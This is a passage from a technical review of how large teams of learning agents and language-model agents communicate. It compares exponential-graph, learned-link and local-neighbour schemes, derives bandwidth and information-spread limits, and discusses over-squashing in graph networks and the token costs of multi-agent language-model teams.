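| Offshore wind farm | 65.6 ± 0.5 | 66.7 ± 0.5 | 65.9 ± 0.9 | 65.3 ± 1.3 | 66.2 ± 0.4 |

The first row is the best evidence that messages matter more in larger teams. With 50 components, agents without messages scored 26.4, about the same as ExpoComm's 27.3 with one link. With 100 components, the score without messages halved, while ExpoComm's did not change.

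In the second row, inspecting one component reveals something about the others, so sharing results should help. The scores vary too much between runs to rank the methods with confidence, although ExpoComm at least avoided the very poor runs that lowered the score of the team without messages. The results are clearer on the same task with 50 components, where ExpoComm scored 43.8 with one link, compared with 24.8 for the team without messages, and the runs differed by only about five points.

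On the wind farm, messages made almost no difference. One link per agent scored slightly lower than no communication, and random links scored best. This is probably because a turbine fails when any of its own components fails, and the farm's total risk is the sum over turbines, so an agent needs to know about its own turbine and little about the other 49.

Random links also compare well with ExpoComm's exponential graph. Suppose each of 100 agents listens to one randomly chosen agent per step, and the choice changes every step. The share of agents who have missed a piece of news starts at 99% and is squared at each step, so after about nine steps fewer than one agent is still uninformed, on average. The exponential graph needs seven. Because the difference in speed is so small, ExpoComm's memory and auxiliary loss may explain much of its advantage over agents without messages. The exponential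 graph does spread the sending more evenly, because with random listening a few agents have to send about four messages per step while others send none.

### Moving to a larger team without retraining

Because a rule determines the links, engineers can add agents without choosing the new links themselves. A Battle team that grows from 20 to 64 agents gets one more jump length, and its one-peer cycle grows from five steps to six. The information agents receive is then slightly older than it was in training, which they can plausibly tolerate.

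Li and colleagues tested this by training teams in small battles and then having the methods play one another in larger ones, with 200 games for each pair. ExpoComm and the random graphs both transferred well compared with the other methods, and ExpoComm did better when each agent had only one link. Because the test only ranks the methods against one another, it doesn't measure how much performance a team loses when it grows. Measuring that would have required training a team at the larger size as well.

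### Learning to close links

Under a fixed rule, agents send messages whether or not anyone needs them. *Sparse Topology-Aware Pairwise Scoring for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPS, a scheme in which agents learn which links to open at each step but can choose only from those in a fixed network, the static exponential graph. In a team of 100, each agent chooses among 7 candidates instead of 99.

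For each candidate link from i to j, a small network computes a score

ℓᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two agents' internal states and eᵢⱼ is a learned description of the kind of link. The logistic function turns the score into a probability θ that the link opens. After training, the rule is simply to open the link if the score is positive.

Unlike IC3Net's gates, which learn by trial and error, these decisions learn through gradients. SOPS makes this possible with a soft version of the decision,

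y = sigmoid((log(θ / (1 − θ)) + ε) / T),

where ε is random noise and T is a temperature. The link opens if y is above one half, which happens with probability θ. When training computes the gradients, it pretends that the agent used y itself, which changes smoothly with the score. With θ = 0.8 and no noise, y is 0.80 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at 0.3. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 during training therefore moves y towards the hard decisions that the agents will make later. Fixed temperatures gave worse results.

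The score depends on the recipient's internal state hⱼ. Training requires no extra communication for this because one machine holds all the states. A deployed agent would have to get them from its candidates, which would mean receiving up to seven extra lists of numbers per step with 100 agents. Traffic would still grow only with log₂ N, but these lists could add as much traffic as closing links removes.

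Deng and colleagues tested SOPS with 20 to 121 agents and trained each method three times. They also ran Battle with 100 agents on each side and randomly dropped a share of the messages, without retraining. The table shows the share of games won.

| Messages lost | None | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPS | 98% | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| ExpoComm, one-peer | 93% | 87% | 68% | 46% |
| ExpoComm, static | 67% | 64% | 54% | 39% |

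With no losses, the two ExpoComm results are close to those Vora and colleagues measured with the same team size, so two research groups have found that the static version, which sends seven times as many messages, does much worse in this game. The reason is unclear, but Deng and colleagues suggest that agents with more links need more training to use them well.

Lost messages badly hurt the one-peer graph because, when the team size is a power of two, each cycle contains only one route between any two agents. If each message is lost with probability p, the share of routes that survive in a team of N agents, averaged over all destinations, is (1 − p/2) raised to the power log₂ N. For 128 agents, that is 70% when a tenth of messages are lost and 13% when half are. Information that fails to arrive may still arrive in the next cycle, but by then it is older.

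SOPS's lead was much smaller in the maintenance tasks. With 100 components and independent damage, it scored 29.2, compared with 28.6 and 27.2 for the two versions of ExpoComm, and the standard deviations were about 5 to 10 points. On the wind farm, it scored 66.4, compared with 66.0 and 63.8 for ExpoComm. Selecting links clearly helped in the grid games, but the maintenance results are consistent with no benefit.

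To compare learned selection with a simple rule, Deng and colleagues replaced the scoring network with a fixed number of links per agent and chose partners by distance. In battles with 42 agents, teams with two or three links per agent became unstable late in training. Teams with four links were stable but learned more slowly than SOPS and had a lower final win rate. Performance therefore depended on which partners were chosen as well as on having enough links.

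SOPS teams also transferred to larger battles without retraining and kept higher win rates than ExpoComm, whose performance fell as teams grew. The researchers tracked the network as teams trained with 42 agents grew.

| Team size after growth | 81 | 100 | 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open links per agent | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Pairs within two hops | 39% | 27% | 18% |
| Pairs within four hops | 90% | 72% | 53% |

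As the team grew, the load on each agent barely rose, but a smaller share of the team received information quickly. With every candidate link open, more than 80% of the pairs of agents in a team of 121 would be within four hops of each other. The agents had learned which links to close in a team of 42, where closing one hindered the spread of information less.

### A memory of good outcomes

*Large-scale Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning With Exponential Graph Information Communication* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EMAGIC, which keeps the one-peer graph, this time with the correct cycle length. The paper proves that information from any agent reaches all the others within one cycle. In an example with 256 agents, information from one agent had reached all the others by step 8. When each agent instead communicated only with its three nearest teammates, the information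 had reached 44 agents by step 14.

EMAGIC adds a training loss and an episodic memory to the one-peer graph. The loss raises the mutual information between messages that different agents send at the same moment, for much the same purpose as ExpoComm's contrastive loss. The memory is a table of the best total reward the team has obtained from each situation, and training pulls the agents' value estimates towards these records. Good outcomes are rare at first in large teams, so reusing them should speed up learning.

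The memory helped only teams that could already coordinate. In the pursuit game, it raised the reward of agents that communicated and lowered the reward of agents that didn't. The agents that didn't communicate apparently did worse because they kept relearning from mediocre results.

In that game with 61 agents, EMAGIC's average reward settled at about 90. Agents without messages came second, roughly 30 points lower, ahead of ExpoComm, whose results varied widely. This conflicts with ExpoComm's own experiments, but Li, Liu and colleagues compared EMAGIC only with ExpoComm's static version, which did worse than the one-peer version in Battle. That makes it hard to tell how much the new loss and the memory add. They also tested only up to 100 agents, so their 256-agent example shows how far information travels but not how well a team that size would act.

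### Are powers of two the best jumps?

Jumps of 1, 2, 4 and so on don't necessarily spread news fastest for a given number of links. *Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies* (Luo and Shao, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for better jump lengths. Each of 1,024 agents could have 14 neighbours, which allows seven jump lengths in both directions. In a simulation with unreliable links, news reached 90% of the agents after about 18 rounds on the optimized network, compared with 33 on the exponential graph, and took about half as many transmissions.

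The comparison puts the exponential graph at a disadvantage because, with only seven jump lengths, it stops at 64 and lacks the jumps of 128, 256 and 512 that make it fast in a team of that size. A complete two-way version would need 19 neighbours. The speeds are also puzzling. Luo and Shao report that each transmission succeeds 75% of the time. At that rate, a fully connected team should inform practically everyone in two rounds, but in their simulation it had not done so after 120, so something else must have limited the spread. Their results do suggest that better fixed links exist when each agent can have only a few. They do not show whether a team would earn more reward with those links, because no agents learned or acted in the simulation.

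### Talking only to neighbours

Networks that assign links by number give every agent some access to the whole team, but a robot trying to avoid collisions has little use for that. In Vyaltsev and colleagues' system, each robot hears from at most 12 others within five squares. They chose 12 because a robot on a grid can collide in one step only with a robot in one of 12 squares: the four next to it, the four diagonal to it, and the four two squares away in a straight line. A robot that hears from its 12 nearest neighbours therefore hears from every robot it could hit next, whether the team has 50 members or 5,000.

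In the first of the four message rounds per step, every message is the same learned starting value, so it carries no information. Information can travel five squares in each of the other three rounds, so a robot can learn about events up to 15 squares away before it moves. It starts afresh at the next step.

Vyaltsev and colleagues tested their scheme, LC-MAPF, on a warehouse map of 33 × 46 squares. They counted a case as solved if all robots were at their goals at the same moment before time ran out. With four rounds of communication, LC-MAPF solved every test case with up to 160 robots and 94% of those with 192. With 192 robots, it solved 74% of cases using three rounds and none using two. More than four rounds brought no improvement.

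They also limited how many neighbours each robot could hear from in small mazes.

| Cases solved | No neighbours | 1 neighbour | 3 neighbours | 7 neighbours | 12 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 robots | 62% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 robots | 28% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 robots | 6% | 18% | 58% | 79% | 87% |

These figures overstate how much messages help, because the robots had learned to rely on 12 neighbours and then lost them. Robots trained without messages would have learned other ways to cope. A fairer comparison is with MAPF-GPT, which also imitates a central planner but sends no messages. Its network has 85 million parameters, compared with LC-MAPF's 3 million, yet LC-MAPF solved at least as many cases as MAPF-GPT on all four kinds of map.

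LC-MAPF's advantage varied across tests. In the mazes, the typical solution cost was 1.24 times the central planner's for MAPF-GPT and 1.30 times for LC-MAPF. When the researchers added a central procedure that settles conflicts just before the robots move, MAPF-GPT solved the most cases on maps with random obstacles. Local messages seem to do part of that procedure's job without needing a central computer.

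### Five thousand robots

Vyaltsev and colleagues then tested LC-MAPF with 1,000 to 5,000 robots on maps of 256 × 256 squares. The table shows how many steps it took until every robot was at its goal, for different shares of squares blocked by obstacles. The limit was 2,048 steps.

| Robots | No obstacles | 10% blocked | 20% blocked | 30% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 474 | 476 | 486 | 532 |
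| 2,000 | 456 | 497 | 495 | Not solved |
| 3,000 | 476 | 489 | 521 | Not solved |
| 4,000 | 487 | 488 | 531 | Not solved |
| 5,000 | 508 | 500 | 559 | Not solved |

LC-MAPF solved 16 of the 20 cases. The solved cases took about as long as the longest trips would on an empty map, where crossing from corner to corner takes 510 steps, so crowding added little time. The four failures could range from one blocked robot to a general traffic jam, since a single robot stuck in a narrow passage is enough for a case to fail.

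Computing one step took 0.12 seconds for 1,000 robots and 0.65 seconds for 5,000, or about 0.12 and 0.13 milliseconds per robot. If each robot ran its own copy of the network, the time per step would not grow with the team. LC-MAPF therefore meets the strict definition of bounded messages and computation, with a team 50 times as large as those in the ExpoComm experiments.

The computation each robot needs depends on crowding instead of team size, and the largest tests were not very crowded. Five thousand robots fill about 8% of the map, while 64 robots fill at least 14% of a small maze. On the open map, a robot has about nine others within five squares on average, so the limit of 12 neighbours seldom matters. Thousands of robots packed as tightly as those in the mazes would be a harder test. The tests on large maps also included no comparison without messages. The researchers ruled out other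 communicating methods as too slow at that size, but they also report no result there for MAPF-GPT, which doesn't communicate. The experiment shows that local messages remain practical with 5,000 robots, but not how much they help.

The robots also relied on two kinds of help. Each started with a map of distances to its own goal, so the long-range planning was already done and it only had to deal with traffic. The simulator also turned any move that would have caused a collision into a wait. With 192 robots in the warehouse, this happened about 1,200 times per case, or about six times per robot. Physical robots would need their own way of stopping in time. A trial with three real robots worked, but a central system supplied their positions.

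Robots in the field may have to rely on local links. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, point out that rough terrain and unreliable radio limit off-road robots to short-range communication. In their method, agents pass information from neighbour to neighbour over several hops, both during and after training, without a central critic. It matched or beat centrally trained methods in StarCraft battles and simulated robot control. But they assume that the network is always connected, meaning that some chain of neighbours links any two agents. That assumption fails if a robot drives out of everyone's range or the team splits into two groups that can't reach each other.

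### A corridor and a key

Suppose robots 12 and 76 from the earlier warehouse examples, in a team of 100, enter the same corridor from opposite ends. With local links, they hear from each other as soon as they are within five squares. In the one-peer exponential graph, robot 12 sends messages to robot 76 directly, but only at every seventh step. By then, each robot could have driven several squares further in. Robot 12 also uses this link when the two are at opposite ends of the building and have nothing to tell each other.

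The result reverses for the key holder. In the exponential graph, its position can reach every robot within seven steps, although each message also carries information about the other robots. With LC-MAPF's local links, a robot more than 15 squares away never receives that position, because the messages start afresh at every step.

ExpoComm and EMAGIC therefore suit tasks in which agents are alike, a summary of the whole team is useful, and information can be a few steps old. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ExpoComm may do poorly when one particular agent has to reach another. SOPS relaxes this limitation slightly, but only among the partners that the numbering provides. Local links suit tasks in which influence fades quickly with distance and each agent already has any information it needs from further away.

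Warehouse robots need both kinds of information. A designer could link each robot to its 12 nearest neighbours for traffic and add a one-peer link for news such as the key holder's position. Each robot would then receive 13 messages per exchange, whatever the size of the team. None of these experiments tested this combination.

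## What a bounded channel can and cannot carry

A robot that receives 13 messages per exchange has the same communication load in a team of 50 as in a team of 50,000. In the larger team, though, those messages cover a smaller share of events, or cover them later. How much the robot misses depends on how fast information can spread through the team and how much each agent can receive. Both limits hold whatever the agents learn to say.

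### How fast news spreads

Suppose a robot finds a blocked exit and all the others need to know. If each informed robot can tell k others per step, at most (k + 1)ᵗ robots know after t steps. *All-to-All Encode in Synchronous Systems* (2022) gives the same limit for processors in a parallel computer.

| Fewest steps to inform everyone | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 7 | 4 | 2 |
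| 1,000 agents | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 agents | 20 | 10 | 6 |

Agents can reach these figures if any agent can contact any other. *k-ported vs. k-lane Broadcast, Scatter, and Alltoall Algorithms* (2020) describes the standard method. The agent with the news divides the team into k + 1 groups and tells one agent in each of the other k groups. Each informed agent then does the same within its own group.

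A radio that covers the whole building can inform everyone in one step only if one robot has news and the others stay quiet. Short-range radios are slower than the table suggests, because news moves at most one radio range per hop. If the robots stay equally crowded as the team grows, the width of the floor grows in proportion to √N, so a team 100 times as large needs about ten times as many hops.

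### How much an agent can receive

Now suppose each of N agents holds its own fact of h bits, and everyone needs all the facts. If the facts are independent, nobody can work out one from another, so each agent lacks (N − 1)h bits. An agent that receives k messages of b bits per step therefore needs at least

T ≥ (N − 1)h / (kb) steps.

If each of 1,000 agents holds an 8-bit fact and receives one 256-bit message per step, an agent needs at least 999 × 8 / 256 = 31.2, so 32 steps, to receive every other agent's fact. Changing who talks to whom cannot reduce this number, because the formula doesn't depend on it. The number also grows in proportion to N, the number of agents, while the time that news takes to spread grows only with log N. With these message sizes, both limits are eight steps at 256 agents, and capacity is the tighter limit in larger teams.

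The agents need slightly more than 32 steps, because at first no sender knows enough to fill a message. Each agent can know at most 2 facts after one step, 4 after two and 64 after six, and can then add at most 32 per step, so 1,000 agents need at least 36 steps. A team of 1,024 can finish in 36 steps on the exponential graph if each agent keeps a link open until it has passed on everything it knows. The first six jumps take one message each, and the last four take 2, 4, 8 and 16.

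If messages could be any length, ten steps would be enough. *Efficient algorithms for all-to-all communications in multiport message-passing systems* (1997) gives a schedule for this case that, for most team sizes, uses both the fewest rounds and the least data.

If one agent starts with all the information, the two limits add up. Träff (2023), in *Round-optimal n-Block Broadcast Schedules in Logarithmic Time*, shows that one processor can send n blocks of data to all the others in n − 1 + ⌈log₂ p⌉ rounds, where p is the number of processors and each can send and receive one block per round. No schedule can be faster, because the last block can't leave before round n and then has to spread. A server would therefore need 41 rounds to send a 32-message map to 1,000 robots. Each processor can compute its own part of the schedule in time proportional to log p, so the team needs no coordinator.

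The number h measures the information in a report, which can be much less than the report's length. Suppose each robot reports only whether it is stuck, and 1% of robots are stuck at any time. Each report contains about 0.08 bits on average, so 999 reports contain about 81 bits, which fit in one 256-bit message.

Longer messages help too. SCoUT's messages contain 96 numbers, or 3,072 bits at 32 bits per number. In principle, three such messages could hold an 8-bit fact from each of 1,000 agents, and the time information takes to spread would then be the tighter limit. But trained networks encode far less than 32 bits in each number.

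### Tasks that need only a summary

Agents often need a value calculated from everyone's facts, not the facts themselves. For example, to find the lowest battery level in the team, each robot can keep the lowest level it has heard of and pass it on. The message stays 8 bits in a team of any size, and 1,000 robots all know the answer after ten steps on the one-peer exponential graph. Hearing the same level twice doesn't change a robot's result.

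Averages need more care, because counting a value twice distorts the result. In gossip averaging, two agents meet and each replaces its value with the mean of the two. The team's total stays the same, so every agent's value moves towards the true average.

How long this takes depends on which agents can meet. According to *Repeated Averages on Graphs* (2022), the number of pairwise exchanges grows in proportion to n if any two of n agents can meet, to n² on a binary tree and to n³ on a ring. On a ring, a team ten times as large needs about 1,000 times as many exchanges. On a star, where all agents meet only a central hub, the number is also proportional to n, but the exchanges must happen one at a time because each involves the hub.

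On the one-peer exponential graph, the average is exact after one cycle when N is a power of two. Here are four agents who start with 8, 0, 4 and 0, and who take the mean of their own value and the incoming one at each step:

| | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| After a message from 1 place behind | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After a message from 2 places behind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

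Each step halves the weight of every value, so a value that arrived by one route has a weight of 1/N after log₂ N steps. When N is a power of two, there is exactly one route between any two agents, so all values count equally. Ying and colleagues prove this, and *On graphs with finite-time consensus and their use in gradient tracking* (2023) gives a second proof. Ying and colleagues also found that the jumps can come in any order as long as each cycle uses every jump once. With random pairings, the values approach the average only gradually.

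With 1,000 agents, the ten jumps make 1,024 routes, so each agent's result counts 24 values twice. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the result is off by at most about 0.023, and further cycles reduce the error. *Beyond Exponential Graph* (2023) presents other sequences of links that reach the average in finite time, including for team sizes that are not powers of two.

Agents can also count this way. If each robot starts with 1 when it is heading for the loading bay and 0 otherwise, the average times N is the number of robots on their way. An exact average needs slightly longer messages as the team grows. The sum of 1,024 8-bit values takes up to 18 bits, and the sum of a million takes up to 28. But a 256-bit message has room for 14 summaries of 18 bits each.

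Learned schemes have to discover such summaries in training. Li and colleagues write that an ExpoComm agent should ideally preserve everything it receives during a full cycle, but that storing it all would take too much memory. Their networks condense the messages instead. This can work for large teams only if the state has a short description, and even then agents may not find a good summary. In Vanneste and colleagues' label-counting task, the correct answer was a single small number, yet most agents got it wrong in teams of 24.

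### When each agent needs a different fact

Suppose each of 1,024 robots needs to know the position of one particular teammate, and no two robots need the same teammate's position. Each robot then needs only 8 bits, far fewer than its channel can carry. If it knows which teammate to ask and can reach that robot directly, a request and a reply are enough in a team of any size.

In a sparse network, other robots have to forward the fact, so they have to know where it is going. On the exponential graph, a fact for a robot 700 places ahead takes jumps of 4, 8, 16, 32, 128 and 512. In the worst case, √N facts, or 32, meet at one robot halfway through the cycle. With a 10-bit address on each, they take up 576 bits, more than two 256-bit messages can hold. If the robots don't know who needs which fact, they have to forward everything, and each robot again needs at least 32 steps.

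The most demanding case is when every agent has a different fact for every other agent. If each agent delivers its facts directly, one per step, 1,024 agents need 1,023 steps. They can finish in ten steps if they combine and forward facts, but each message then contains 512 facts, because each jump is needed to cover half of all distances. The team therefore sends about five times as much data in total.

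### Over-squashing in graph neural networks

Graph neural networks, which learn from linked data such as molecules or citations, have a similar problem inside a single program. Each node holds a fixed-length list of numbers, and in each layer it combines its list with those of its neighbours, much as CommNet's agents do in each round. After K layers, a node's list depends on every node within K hops, and the number of such nodes can grow exponentially with K. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, named the resulting loss of information over-squashing.

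The test used binary trees. Each leaf had a letter and a distinguishing number, and the root had to output the letter of the leaf whose number matched its own. Any leaf could be the match, so information about all of them had to travel up the tree. With 8 leaves, all four types of network learned the training examples perfectly. With 16, two types still did, but the widely used graph convolutional network (GCN) got only 70% right. With 32, none did, even after seeing the examples tens of thousands of times.

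The two types that handled 16 leaves can weigh or filter incoming messages according to the root's own number. The root can then ignore the half of the tree that doesn't contain the answer. Each list has to hold information about only half the leaves, so these types can handle a tree one level deeper.

The networks failed well below their theoretical capacity. Alon and Yahav calculate that 32 numbers of 32 bits each could distinguish every arrangement of 128 leaves, but in practice networks with lists of that length failed at 32 leaves. Even lists of 512 numbers handled at most 128 leaves, for which 19 numbers should be enough by the same calculation. Training therefore needed about 27 times as much space as the information itself. If learned messages between agents are similarly inefficient, (N − 1)h / (kb) greatly underestimates the time a real team needs.

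Alon and Yahav also took networks that other researchers had tuned to predict the properties of molecules, and connected every atom to every other in the last layer only. This cut the error by 42% on average, while doubling the length of the lists cut it by only 5.5%. Most of the original networks already had enough layers for information to cross the whole molecule, so the extra links probably helped by relieving the squeeze. But connecting all atoms in every layer, which discards the molecule's structure, made the error 1,500% higher.

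The later paper *gLSTM* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) separates this loss from the fading of signals over many layers. In its test, a central node receives a key and a value from each of its neighbours at once. The node learns which key to look up only in the next round, so it must store every pair. The largest GCN tested began to fail with eight neighbours, although the information had travelled only one hop. The node's output still responded to its neighbours, but no more to the one with the requested value than to the others. Blayney and colleagues then gave each node a matrix memory. Recall was perfect until the number of neighbours equalled the matrix's dimension, and then declined slowly. Agents could also use larger memories without sending longer messages, but a memory of fixed size would still have a limited capacity.

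Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Range Oversquashing*, tested the case in which each recipient needs a different fact. In their task, n sources each hold a label, n targets each need the label of one particular source, and everything passes through one central node. Every target is two hops from its source. They prove that the lists the central node computes, taken together over all rounds, must contain at least

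(n / 2b) · log₂(n / 2)

numbers of b bits each. For 1,000 sources and 32-bit numbers, that is about 140. Extra central nodes don't help, because they all receive the same inputs and compute the same lists.

With 200 sources, the formula requires only 21 numbers, but most networks did badly even with 1,024. One network that used attention reached 90% accuracy after long training. A transformer, in which every node attends to every other, scored 100% at every size. It avoids the bottleneck because each target receives input from all the sources, but the number of inputs to each target then grows with the number of sources, which a bounded channel does not allow.

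The central node in these networks sends the same list to all targets, so the list has to contain every label. A server for a team of robots could instead send each robot only the label it needs, which takes 10 bits when there are 1,000 labels. The server would still have to receive a message from every source.

Over-squashing may matter less outside tests designed to cause it. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tried three ways of rewiring graphs to relieve bottlenecks, on eleven standard datasets, and found no consistent improvement. One method raised the best accuracy on a protein dataset from 66.5% to 72.9%, but lowered it on an enzyme dataset from 60.6% to 50.3%. They argue that in most real tasks the useful information is nearby, or a network can process it in separate parts. This doesn't refute Alon and Yahav's result on molecules, because Kormann and colleagues used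 different datasets and did not test a fully connected last layer.

Their explanation fits the results for teams of agents. Messages made almost no difference on the wind farm, where each agent needed to know about its own turbine. In LC-MAPF, messages from 12 neighbours were enough for each robot because only those neighbours could hit it next. Kormann and colleagues suggest measuring where the relevant information lies before designing networks to gather it from far away. Designers of agent teams could do the same by checking how much reward a team loses when each agent acts without information from beyond a given distance.

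### What free communication would buy

If sending messages did not reduce a team's reward, every agent could send everything it observed. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) calculate how much easier this would make the team's planning. Their model, COM-MTDP, adds messages to a team decision problem like the Dec-POMDP, and each message can reduce the team's reward.

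They first prove that, when messages are free, no policy beats one in which every agent always shares its full observation. Agents that share everything can imitate any team that shares less, because each can work out what it would have known under the other policy. Full sharing also gives all agents the same information, so the team can plan as a single decision-maker would.

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a team can earn at least a given reward within a fixed number of steps.

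| | One agent's view reveals the state | All views together reveal the state | Even all views together leave doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Messages may have a cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

An algorithm can solve a problem in P in time polynomial in the size of its description. A PSPACE problem needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but the known algorithms for the hardest ones take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems are harder still. Free messages reduce the general problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, and to P if the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. If sending messages carries a penalty, the problem is no easier in the worst case, because the penalty may be too high for the agents to use them.

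Free communication in this model means that there is no penalty for sending messages, and also that they reach every teammate instantly and without errors, each can hold a full observation, and agents remember everything they receive. In a team of 1,000, each agent would receive 999 observations per step. A bounded channel cannot deliver this, so the proof doesn't apply to it. If sending carries no penalty but messages are too short to be useful, the team is no better off than without them, and the worst case is NEXP-complete again.

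These results also don't make planning easy for large teams. Pynadath and Tambe point out that even a problem in P can be impractical, because the time it takes is polynomial in the number of states. Ten robots on a floor of 1,000 squares have about 10³⁰ possible arrangements. Deciding when to communicate is also hard. For an agent that has just seen the team reach its goal and must decide whether to tell the others, Pynadath and Tambe's exact method takes time that grows as (|S| · |Ω|)ᵀ, where |S| is the number of states, |Ω| the number of joint observations and T the number of steps. With 100 states, ten joint observations and five steps, that is 10¹⁵.

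### How much, and how soon

Whether an agent's communication load can stay bounded depends on how much it must know about the rest of the team, and how soon. An agent that needs F bits within D steps must receive at least F/D bits per step. If the information can come from any teammate, D must also be at least log N / log(k + 1). The table shows these limits for warehouse robots that have 15 steps to learn about anything beyond their immediate surroundings.

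| What each robot needs to know | Bits needed as the team grows | Can the cost stay bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Which robots it could hit next | Fixed | Yes, with links to its 12 nearest neighbours |
| Where the key holder is | Fixed | Up to 32,768 robots if each tells one other per step |
| How many robots are heading for the loading bay | Grow with log N | Up to 32,768 robots, with slightly longer messages |
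| Where every robot is | Grow with N | No |

The table assumes that each fact needs to arrive only once. If the robots' positions change and every robot needs a full update every ten steps, each robot has to receive about 800 bits per step in a team of 1,000, and about 8,000 in a team of 10,000.

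## Whether teams of language-model agents meet the same limit

Agents that learn their messages from reward start with no shared language, whereas agents built on large language models can talk to one another from the first step because each model has already learned language from text. Chen and colleagues treat this as the main difference between the two kinds of team. Language-model teams avoid the deadlock that stalled early learned schemes, in which a message is useless until the receiver understands it. The main thing left to design or learn is who writes to whom, and when.

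### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, points out that a team uses computation twice for a text message, once when the sender generates it token by token and again when the receiver processes it. If the sender broadcasts to 99 teammates, it generates the message once and the team processes it 99 times.

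If each message has 200 tokens and each call to the model also needs 1,000 tokens of instructions, an agent that hears from all N − 1 teammates reads 1,000 + 200(N − 1) tokens. Each agent's input therefore grows linearly with N. The team reads N times as much, so its total input grows with N².

In the one-peer exponential graph, each agent would instead receive one message per round and pass on a 200-token summary, for log₂ N rounds, rounded up. This takes more model calls, and because agents typically reread their earlier messages at each call, an agent reads 1,000 + 200t tokens in round t.

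| Tokens read until everyone has heard from everyone | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to all, one agent | 2,800 | 20,800 | 200,800 |
| All to all, whole team | 28,000 | 2.1 million | 201 million |
| One message per round, one agent | 6,000 | 12,600 | 21,000 |
| One message per round, whole team | 60,000 | 1.3 million | 21 million |

With ten agents, the sparse network more than doubles the amount of text the agents read, because every extra call repeats the instructions. With 1,000 agents, it cuts that amount by about 90%. But the agents have to make ten calls in sequence, and a 200-token summary has to hold whatever an agent needs to know about the other 999.

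The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, also limits long conversations. If 100 agents all talk to one another, each receives 19,800 new tokens per round and fills a 128,000-token window in the seventh round. With 1,000 agents, even a million-token window lasts only five rounds. Agents also find it harder to pick out relevant sentences as the transcript grows, much as attention weights become diluted in larger teams.

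Writing can be a bottleneck too, as it was for the agents in *Theory of Scene* that lost decisions while writing about 99 teammates.

Instead of text, agents can send each other the lists of numbers that their models compute internally. Liu reviews 18 methods that do this. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal list of 4,096 numbers takes up about 131,000 bits, though much of that may not be useful information. Sending these lists can save the work of turning numbers into text and back, but people can't read them, and they work only between models with compatible internals. They also don't change which agents message each other, so an agent that hears from everyone still has to process N − 1 messages.

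### Does agreement require a fully connected network?

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adapts five classic problems from distributed computing for language-model agents. In the consensus task, for example, all agents must end up with the same value, 0 or 1. In the leader-election task, exactly one agent must declare itself leader. Agents can message only their direct neighbours, and in these two tasks they get 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the diameter of the network, which is enough for information to cross the whole network and come back.

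The sparse networks were of three kinds. Small-world networks have mostly local links and a few shortcuts, scale-free networks have a few hubs with many links, and Delaunay networks connect agents that are near each other on a flat map.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, ran the same tasks with 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents. They kept the language model fixed and varied the network, including chains, hierarchies and a fully connected network. Only the fully connected network reached consensus consistently. The table shows what the attempts with 100 agents took, including those that failed.

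| Consensus task, 100 agents | Rounds | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3 | 2.6 million |
| Scale-free | 11 | 5.7 million |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 8.3 million |
| Small-world | 15 | 10.7 million |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.3 million |

The sparse networks used two to seven times as many tokens because they ran for more rounds. The number of rounds was set by the budget of 2D + 1, so it doesn't measure how quickly the agents agreed. Full connection also used fewer tokens than expected from the N² formula. When the team grew from 50 to 100 agents, the number of links quadrupled but token use rose only 2.3-fold, so messages were presumably short or agents left many links unused.

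Orogat and colleagues conclude that coordination depends on the network and not on the agents' intelligence. They attribute the failures to sparse networks splitting into clusters that cannot merge. But the networks were connected and the agents had enough rounds, so every agent could have heard from every other, at least indirectly. The method for finding a team's lowest battery level would work on any of these networks. Each agent would pass on the alphabetically first name it has heard of, along with the value chosen by the agent with that name, and adopt that value.

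The agents evidently failed to settle on such a rule. Grötschla and colleagues read transcripts from their tests and found that some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others assumed a strategy without telling their neighbours.

A study that uses one model also can't show how much the choice of model matters. Grötschla and colleagues tested ten models on sparse networks of 4 to 16 agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached consensus in every run, while Llama 4 Scout did so in 67%. So a capable model can reach agreement in small teams without a fully connected network.

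The evidence for 100 agents is much more limited. Grötschla and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash at that size. Its success rate fell to nearly zero on all five tasks, although it had reached consensus in 85% of the smaller runs. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because a single dissenting agent makes the whole team fail. If each agent independently had a 98% chance of giving the common answer, a team of 9 would agree 83% of the time and a team of 100 only 13%.

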